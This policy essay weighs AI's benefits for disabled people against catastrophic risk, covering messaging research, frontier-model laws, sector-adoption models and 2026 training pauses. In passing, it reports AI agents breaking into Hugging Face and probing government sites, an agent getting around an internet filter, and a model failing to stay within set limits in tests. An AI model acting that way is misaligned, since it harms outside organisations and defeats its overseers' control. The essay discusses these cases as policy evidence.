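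The researchers are open about their political aim. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risks. The team wants to campaign on jobs and children first, then use the public pressure to win broader rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. These rules could also reduce catastrophic risk. The researchers accept that the plan might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

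This is close to the reverse of the distraction claim, because concern about present harms would win support for measures against a risk that most people rarely think about. Campaigning this way is honest if the warnings about jobs are accurate and the campaigners are open about their wider goal. But someone who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots has not agreed to slow down medical AI, and campaigners should not claim that they have.

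### Good news can make a technology seem safer

Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked whether talk of one danger weakens concern about another. Psychologists studying other technologies have asked a separate question, whether talk of a benefit weakens concern about a danger.

In practice, risks and benefits often rise together. Doctors use chemotherapy despite its dangers because it saves lives, and they would stop if it didn't. Yet people tend to judge that the riskier something is, the less good it does. Efendić (2021), in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, notes that this puzzled researchers for a long time. The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people rely on their overall feeling about something instead of assessing its risks and benefits separately. If they like it, they assume it is both useful and safe.

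*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reported two experiments on this. The first put people under time pressure so that they would analyse less and rely more on feeling. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger, as the explanation predicts.

*Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (Slovic, 2009) describes the second experiment, in which people read information meant to make them feel better or worse about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. People who learned that a technology had great benefits also judged it less risky, and those who learned that it was very risky judged it less beneficial.

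*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports a correlation of −0.74 between judgments of risk and benefit, where −1 would mean that one always fell in exact proportion as the other rose. The margin of error was very wide, from −0.92 to −0.30. That is about what a dozen data points would give, so the figure probably compares group averages, and the link within any one person's mind may be weaker. Efendić's replication, with two larger studies and stricter analysis, again found a strong negative relationship across three technologies.

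If people think about AI in the same way, a story about Casey Harrell's speech implant could make them less worried about AI agents, and a story about agents breaking into a company could make them doubt that speech implants do much good. Both would be mistakes, because the implant and the agents are different systems. These mistakes are easy to make because both systems are called "AI", whereas few people would judge the safety of a nuclear weapon by the usefulness of an X-ray.

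The affect heuristic would also explain why existential-risk headlines increased worry about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. If the headlines made people feel worse about AI in general, they might expect more harm of every kind. If so, warnings about extinction are more likely to weaken the public's appreciation of AI's benefits than its concern about AI's other dangers.

Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this on AI, because some participants read only about benefits and everyone in the third study rated both risks and benefits. But they discuss effect sizes only for the existential-risk headlines. The results for nuclear power and food preservatives are a good reason for caution about one-sided messages, but we won't know how large the effect is for AI until someone tests the heuristic on it directly.

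### Polls on benefits and risks together

Many people seem able to see both sides. In the 2023 Ipsos survey that Jecker and colleagues cite, 52% of people were nervous about AI products and 54% thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. These add up to 106%, so at least 6% of people gave both answers, and the true figure could be much higher.

A 2025 European survey reported by Trippenbach and colleagues gives a clearer result. More than 70% of Europeans thought AI and robots improved productivity at work, and 84% thought AI needed careful management to protect privacy and make workplace decisions transparent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 54% agreed with both. But wanting careful management is a mild form of concern, and it is weak evidence of worry about extinction.

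Other polls from 2025 found more anxiety. In a Pew survey of American workers, 36% felt hopeful about AI at work and 33% felt overwhelmed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans worried that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland and found that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

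In various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that share has held fairly steady. But when people list important problems, they rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. These polls were all taken before the agents' attacks on outside companies in 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Headlines, success stories and a pair of essays

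In 2014, Hawking told the BBC about a benefit of AI and warned of its danger, but the BBC's headline included only the warning. Someone who read only the headline would not have learned that he was speaking through a system that used AI. The Washington Post's headline included both that Hawking had "just got an AI upgrade" and his fear that AI could end mankind.

Jecker and colleagues cite that Washington Post article but quote only its warning. This is understandable, since they were illustrating the rise of frightening predictions. Still, it shows how easily the benefit gets left out, even by writers who complain that AI's benefits are neglected.

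The Washington Post's headline was still misleading in one respect, because it used "AI" for both Hawking's word predictor and the machine that might end mankind. Hawking had distinguished "primitive" AI from "full" AI, but a reader of the headline could easily have concluded that he was using the thing he feared. Coverage that mentions both the benefit and the risk can still mislead people if they cannot tell which systems each involves.

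Company stories about disabled users usually have the opposite fault. ElevenLabs' count of restored voices and Paradromics' perfectly decoded sentences may be accurate but still mislead because they omit failures. Companies are unlikely to advertise cases like the one retold in SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026), in which a blind person's app gave instructions for chewing an ointment. That person decided not to use AI for such tasks for now, and to "always confirm with a human".

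Success stories can also make one disabled person seem to speak for all. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stop shaming the use of AI* (2026), a writer with a damaged arm describes dictating everything and using AI to remove the swearing and mistaken words from the transcript. She is angry at people who say nobody should ever write with AI, but she is careful to speak only for herself, and mentions a study in which 54 queer disabled fiction writers were "markedly more pessimistic than others" about the technology. Deccan Herald's *Smart for some, a crutch for others* (2026) likewise describes disabled people as "not unified on AI".

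Disabled people often give a more balanced account than the companies do. Murinko (2026), a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who trained as a lawyer, writes in *How AI Gave Me Access* that he struggled at law school to lift heavy casebooks and turn their pages until his professors let him use online databases. He now calls AI "a lifeline" because it helps him read and work through complex material, but he also takes seriously people's fears about jobs, art, energy use, education and the loss of human agency.

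Murinko reassures readers by arguing that people also feared factory machines, photography and the internet, and that society adapted by creating safeguards. This is a reasonable reply to most of the fears he lists, but it does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to adapt. An article can therefore be fair about AI's everyday benefits and harms and still leave out its existential risk.

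Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about both sides, but in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about the benefits of powerful AI, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about its dangers, including AI that turns against people, weapons of mass destruction, seizures of power and economic disruption. Unlike the 2014 headlines, both essays concern the same kind of system, so readers can compare its benefits and dangers, but only if they read both.

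Critics had objected to this kind of writing before the second essay appeared. Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers, and saw the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies use existential risk to present themselves as safety-minded and escape pressure over the harm they already do. Both criticisms apply to Amodei's position. Anthropic gains if readers believe it is the careful company that should build powerful AI, though Amodei has at least as strong a commercial interest in the hopeful essay.

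### What an accurate message must contain

An accurate message about both sides has to name the system that provides the benefit and the system that creates the danger. It should say how many people benefit and how often the tool fails, and give the risk as a range with a date. It also has to say whether people could have the benefit without the risk, because otherwise readers will assume that they must accept both or neither. For speech implants and existential risk, it might read:

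A brain implant lets a man with ALS talk at 56 words a minute, though by his own rating only about half his sentences were correct straight away. Only dozens of people have experimental brain implants of any kind. Speech implants do not need the most advanced AI. Far more powerful systems might speed up the search for a cure for ALS, but they might also kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Many informed estimates of that risk this century fall between 0.4% and 10%, and nobody knows which is right.

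This is too long for a headline, but it would fit in the opening paragraphs of a news story. A message about image descriptions would have to differ, because they rely more on general-purpose models.

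## Which policies keep the benefits while lowering the risk?

Much of what AI does for disabled people does not depend on the systems that might cause a catastrophe, so governments can reduce the risk without giving up most of the help. To judge a policy, they need to know which benefits people would lose or have to wait for, and how the policy would make a catastrophe less likely. Even a strict rule may do little to reduce the risk if it applies to the wrong systems.

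### No special limits

The simplest policy is to have no rules specific to AI and rely on the laws that cover every product, such as those on negligence and fraud. The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for this in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls it "a form of murder" to prevent an AI from existing when it could have saved people.

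Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure disease and treat ageing. If he is right, people will die who could have been saved for each day its development is delayed, even when the delay is worth it.

Politicians usually decide smaller questions than whether to allow superintelligence, such as whether a company may release one new frontier model in October or must wait until January. Someone who opposes the wait because it would lead to deaths has to show that this model would prevent deaths that existing tools would not, and that the wait would cause more deaths than it is likely to prevent. Andreessen shows neither when he argues that because AI in general can do good, slowing any part of it does harm.

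A Fortune (2023) commentary asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Some people accept it as a side effect, including Aguirre, who admits that his plan to ban the most powerful systems would delay cures. But many restrictions would have no such effect. For example, holding back a new chatbot for three months would not lengthen the current trial of Insilico's lung drug, though it might delay drugs that scientists would have discovered with its help. Anyone who says that slowing AI causes deaths should try to estimate how many.

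Nobody knows in advance which model will lead to a cure, as supporters of Andreessen could point out. But this makes the benefit of any one model uncertain too, so they can't treat the lost lives as fact while dismissing the danger as speculation.

Without special limits, the risk falls only if companies choose to reduce it. Fear of lawsuits gives them some reason to, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, so a catastrophe that kills a billion people would cost it little more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Companies can also easily withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September six technology companies signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits, but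 it was voluntary, according to MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*.

### Precaution or cost-benefit analysis?

The legal scholar John McGinnis makes a more academic argument against regulating AI now to reduce existential risk. He thinks the case is overwhelming because AI's benefits are substantial and certain, while experts disagree about whether the risk exists. He argues that regulators should wait until they know more. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) sets out his argument and tries to answer it.

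This looks like cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected gains and losses. But that analysis requires a probability, not agreement among experts, and even a fairly low probability can justify a lot of caution when everyone's life is at stake. Jones uses this kind of calculation to estimate that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk. McGinnis also counts the benefits of AI as a whole, when a regulation sacrifices only the benefits it would prevent or delay. A rule on agents that write code, for example, has no obvious downside for someone who uses captions.

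His advice to wait would be sensible if people could undo the damage later. Druzin and colleagues start instead from the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. An influential version in the 1992 Rio Declaration states that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Small island states had relied on the same idea in climate negotiations a year earlier, when Vanuatu's ambassador said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The evidence on climate change was weaker then than it is now.

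Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, together with the human right to life, obliges every state to act against the existential risk from AI. The law is less settled than their conclusion suggests, because a World Trade Organization panel they cite found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as part of general international law. The obligation would bind only states, since human rights law does not directly bind companies.

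The precautionary principle can also be too strict. Druzin and colleagues want developers to prove that their products are safe, and regulators to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms. Taken literally, that would ban a captioning app built on a large neural network, because nobody fully understands how such networks work. Precaution can even be a reason to avoid delay, because if someone with ALS dies while a treatment is delayed, that is irreversible too. Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example against outbreaks of disease.

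Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and leading critic of the precautionary principle, offers a narrower version that avoids some of these problems. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" applies only to potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can work out. He would allow a large margin of safety in such cases but have regulators choose the least burdensome way to achieve it. Regulators could not restrict speech decoders, for example, if a rule without that restriction would protect people just as well.

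AI only partly fits Sunstein's description, because experts do give probabilities, though these vary widely. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis and supporters of Sunstein's principle should still agree on measures that clearly reduce the risk and require little sacrifice, such as preventing AI agents from reaching other people's computers during tests. They are more likely to disagree about a ten-year ban on frontier training, which could delay a great deal of medical progress.

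### Duties for the most capable models

The European Union and two American states impose extra duties on the developers of the largest models. All three set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, because a company can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do.

| Law | Who has the duties | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, or that the European Commission designates | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft | August 2025 |
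| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Large developers, with the same two thresholds | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

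Small makers of assistive technology are very unlikely to have any of these duties. Casey Harrell's speech decoder is tiny compared with a frontier model. If a company's app sends blind people's photographs to another firm's model, the duties belong to the firm that trained the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts a model counts as the developer of a new one only if the adaptation takes more than about a third of the computation that went into the original, which a small company could not afford. OpenAI or Google would have the duties even for a model they advertised to blind people, which is reasonable because the same model could also write code or run as an agent.

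So the direct harm to disabled people is small. They may be harmed indirectly, for instance if a developer raises its prices, or releases a model later in Europe and so delays every app that depends on it. Some assistive products could also fall under the EU Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, which include some medical devices.

Disabled people also have an interest in those high-risk rules, which cover software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Hiring software falls under the earlier date. Developers get more time to comply, but the delay can hurt disabled people, just as delaying a product can, because those who can't complete an automated interview with a screen reader will wait longer for protection.

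It is harder to tell how much these laws reduce the risk of catastrophe. The EU rules require developers to reduce the dangers they find, and the Commission can fine those that don't. California's law relies mostly on publicity and does not give the state a general power to block a release. Publicity helps if outsiders can spot a weak safety plan and the company cares what they think.

The reporting duties also have gaps. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not physically hurt anyone, so a developer might not have to report a similar case. But regulators need to know about near misses, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of them.

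Like Aguirre's proposed cap, thresholds based on computation miss small biological models, and more dangerous systems will fit under them as methods improve. Lowering a threshold would catch some of these, but it would also catch more harmless models, perhaps including some that describe pictures. Adding a second test based on what a model can do, such as work unsupervised or help with virology, would better separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

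### Letting safer sectors go first

Governments can also regulate how people use AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but may cause a disaster. In their model, each sector can switch to the new technology or keep the old one. If the disaster happens, some sectors that switched cannot go back, and the damage there continues. A more capable technology does more harm.

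Waiting helps because each year without a disaster gives people a little more reason to think there won't be one. But this learning can be slow. Suppose people start by thinking there is a 10% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, and that if it does, the disaster will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, they should still think there is about a 4% chance.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should switch when this year's gain is greater than the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. If the old technology produces 1 unit a year in a sector, their condition becomes:

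y − 1 > p × k × [1/(r − h) + (d − y)/(r − g)]

Here y is the new technology's output, d is the yearly damage it would do after a disaster, p is the chance that the disaster arrives this year, and k is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The old technology improves at rate h and the new one at rate g. People discount the future at rate r. In the brackets, 1/(r − h) is the value of the old output the sector would lose for good, and the other term is the value of all the later damage minus the new technology's continued output.

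Some invented numbers show how much sectors can differ. Suppose the new technology produces 1.2 units, with r at 5%, h at 1% and g at 3%. If the damage in captioning would only cancel out the output (d = 1.2) and the chance of being unable to switch back is 5%, captioning should adopt the technology if the chance of disaster is below 16% a year. If the damage in running power grids would be twice as great (d = 2.4) and the chance of being unable to switch back is 50%, power grids should wait until the chance of disaster is below about 0.5% a year.

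If the technology improves by 4% a year instead of 3%, the limit for power grids falls to about 0.3%. This is because the damage it can do also grows faster, and because a short delay loses only a small part of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman call this result paradoxical, since one might expect people to be keener to adopt a technology that improves faster.

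Companies would adopt the technology too quickly if they did not have to pay for all the harm it did to others. They might also start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They recommend a different tax for each sector or, if that is impractical, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough.

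This approach suits assistive technology well. Captions and image descriptions could spread now, while AI stayed out of power grids and weapons. But adopting even an assistive tool can be hard to reverse. If a library replaces the people who read aloud to blind visitors with an app, it can't easily bring them back when the app proves unreliable. Paying for some human help during the first years would make the change easier to undo.

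Restricting where AI is used gives much less protection against systems that escape before anyone adopts them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a ban on AI in banks or power stations would not have stopped them. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as lost output, and acknowledge that this may not be suitable for existential risk. Their model is more useful for thinking about cyberattacks, mass unemployment and the slow loss of human influence over the economy.

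They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, people learn both by waiting and by building or using more of the technology, but this expansion may be impossible to undo. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a company can expand the technology in each period. The regulator sets each new cap based on the evidence so far.

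Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that their speed limit gives the best guaranteed result even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. Roughly, a company may go slower than the limit so that it can still hold back if bad news arrives later. If that caution is worthwhile for a company that is keener on the technology than society is, it is worthwhile for society too. They also show that regulators would have no reason to abandon the policy partway through.

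Their proof assumes that a regulator can measure how far the technology has gone and enforce the cap, but they don't specify what to measure for AI. The choice matters a lot for disabled people, because a cap on the number of users would keep blind people waiting for an image describer, with little effect on the chance that anyone loses control of it. A cap on the computation used in training, or on how long an agent may work unsupervised, would address the danger more directly.

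### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Pausing frontier training is a more drastic policy, and companies tried limited versions of it in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

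In September, after another OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access, the company announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. It would resume only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits people set for it, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

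These pauses applied to training, tests and unreleased models, and both companies kept launching products. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*), and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). No known reports describe a disabled person losing an assistive tool because of the pauses, though nobody seems to have studied the question.

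The clearest loss was GPT-6.1 Astra. It might have described pictures better than earlier models or filled in web forms more reliably for people who can't use a mouse. But someone who lets an agent into their bank account needs it to stay within its limits, so the fault that made the model dangerous to others would also have made it a poor assistant. The wording of OpenAI's September announcement is more worrying for disabled users because it covered running the most capable models with tools as well as training. If a government applied the same rule to products already on sale, people who depend on agents to operate a computer could suddenly lose them.

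The pauses reduced the immediate danger, because an agent that isn't running can't break into anything. They also gave engineers time to repair the barriers around the agents. But one agent got around the internet filter on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. So the August pause had not fixed the general problem, and a fixed-length pause may end before the repairs are finished.

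These pauses lasted weeks, and each company chose what to stop, so a long pause might not be equally painless. If every company stopped frontier training for ten years, image descriptions might improve more slowly and some cures might come later.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. One is that development might continue elsewhere, perhaps in secret or in less cooperative countries. The events of September partly support him. While OpenAI's broader pause was in force, Google announced a new frontier model, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026). One company can't hold back the industry by pausing alone. But OpenAI also needed to stop its own agents from getting out, which didn't depend on what Google did.

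A pause might also come too early. If nothing bad happens, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would be useful. Bostrom has a similar worry, that unheeded warnings discredit the people who gave them. The open letter of March 2023 is close to such a case, since it asked for a six-month pause and neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed. Governments could reduce the problem of pausing too early by making a pause depend on evidence, such as an escaped agent or a failed test, and announcing in advance what would end it. The public could then see why the pause began and whether it had worked.

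Bostrom worries that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause. When it ended, developers could use all the improvements at once, and AI might make a dangerous leap. This is a strong objection to a long pause that ends abruptly, but it hardly applies to a two-week pause. Regulators could also let developers resume gradually under a speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's, so that they could not make all the delayed progress in a month.

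He also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent, and people would never get the benefits of superintelligence. An expiry date would help, because the pause would end unless politicians voted to extend it. But it might also end before the systems were safe. OpenAI's pause has a different weakness, because the company itself decides when the safeguards are good enough, while losing money every week it waits. An outside body with no stake in the company should make that judgement.

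Other objections to a pause are harder to answer. If governments exempted national security from it, work might move from companies to armies, with more secrecy and more emphasis on weapons. Enforcing a pause worldwide might also take enough surveillance to make governments more authoritarian. The surveillance would be manageable while frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But if people could eventually train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to monitor far more machines. These are good reasons to prefer short pauses with a definite purpose, and to use the time to make later pauses unnecessary.

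Bostrom accepts that a failed campaign for a pause could also do some good, for instance by persuading governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

### Paying for access directly

If governments want disabled people to benefit from AI, they can pay for tools such as speech implants and require companies to make their products usable for them. These limits on AI would not provide those benefits themselves. At Paradromics's early price estimate, implants for a thousand people would cost $150 million to $250 million, before surgery and support. A government could afford that however strictly it restricted frontier models.

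Some of the legal basis already exists. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities commits its member countries to promote research on assistive technology, with priority for affordable products. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required many products and services to be accessible, including smartphones, e-books, banking and online shops. The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI holds great potential for those with disabilities* argues that general laws like these should play a larger part in governing AI. One advantage of such laws is that they cover the product a person uses, whatever the size of the model behind it.

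The American Foundation for the Blind makes recommendations at the end of the survey by Silverman and colleagues. It wants governments to fund research on disabled people's specific needs and set enforceable rules against discrimination by software that screens job applicants or decides on health benefits. Developers should make each update accessible at launch, train speech recognisers on more varied voices, and give blind users some way to check a description. Companies that use AI in hiring or insurance should tell people whether a human or an algorithm made the decision.

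Few of these measures would do much about catastrophic risk, and the foundation does not claim that they would. But they would reduce the harm that caution can do to disabled people. The best example is the proposal for tools that run on a person's own device, which would keep working if a company had to withdraw its frontier model. These tools would also protect privacy, and people can lose access to AI without that protection. Some survey respondents said their employers had banned AI tools over privacy concerns, and that the tools would have helped them considerably at work.

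Governments should still consider which kinds of assistive AI they pay for. A speech recogniser that understands slurred speech adds almost nothing to the risk. An agent that can operate any website for someone who can't see it or use a mouse is very useful, but the same skills would help an agent act without permission. The foundation recommends designing documents and websites to be accessible, with AI's help where appropriate, so that disabled users don't have to repair them with their own tools. Blind people and others who rely on agents could then fill in forms themselves, even if a government had ordered the agents to be stopped.
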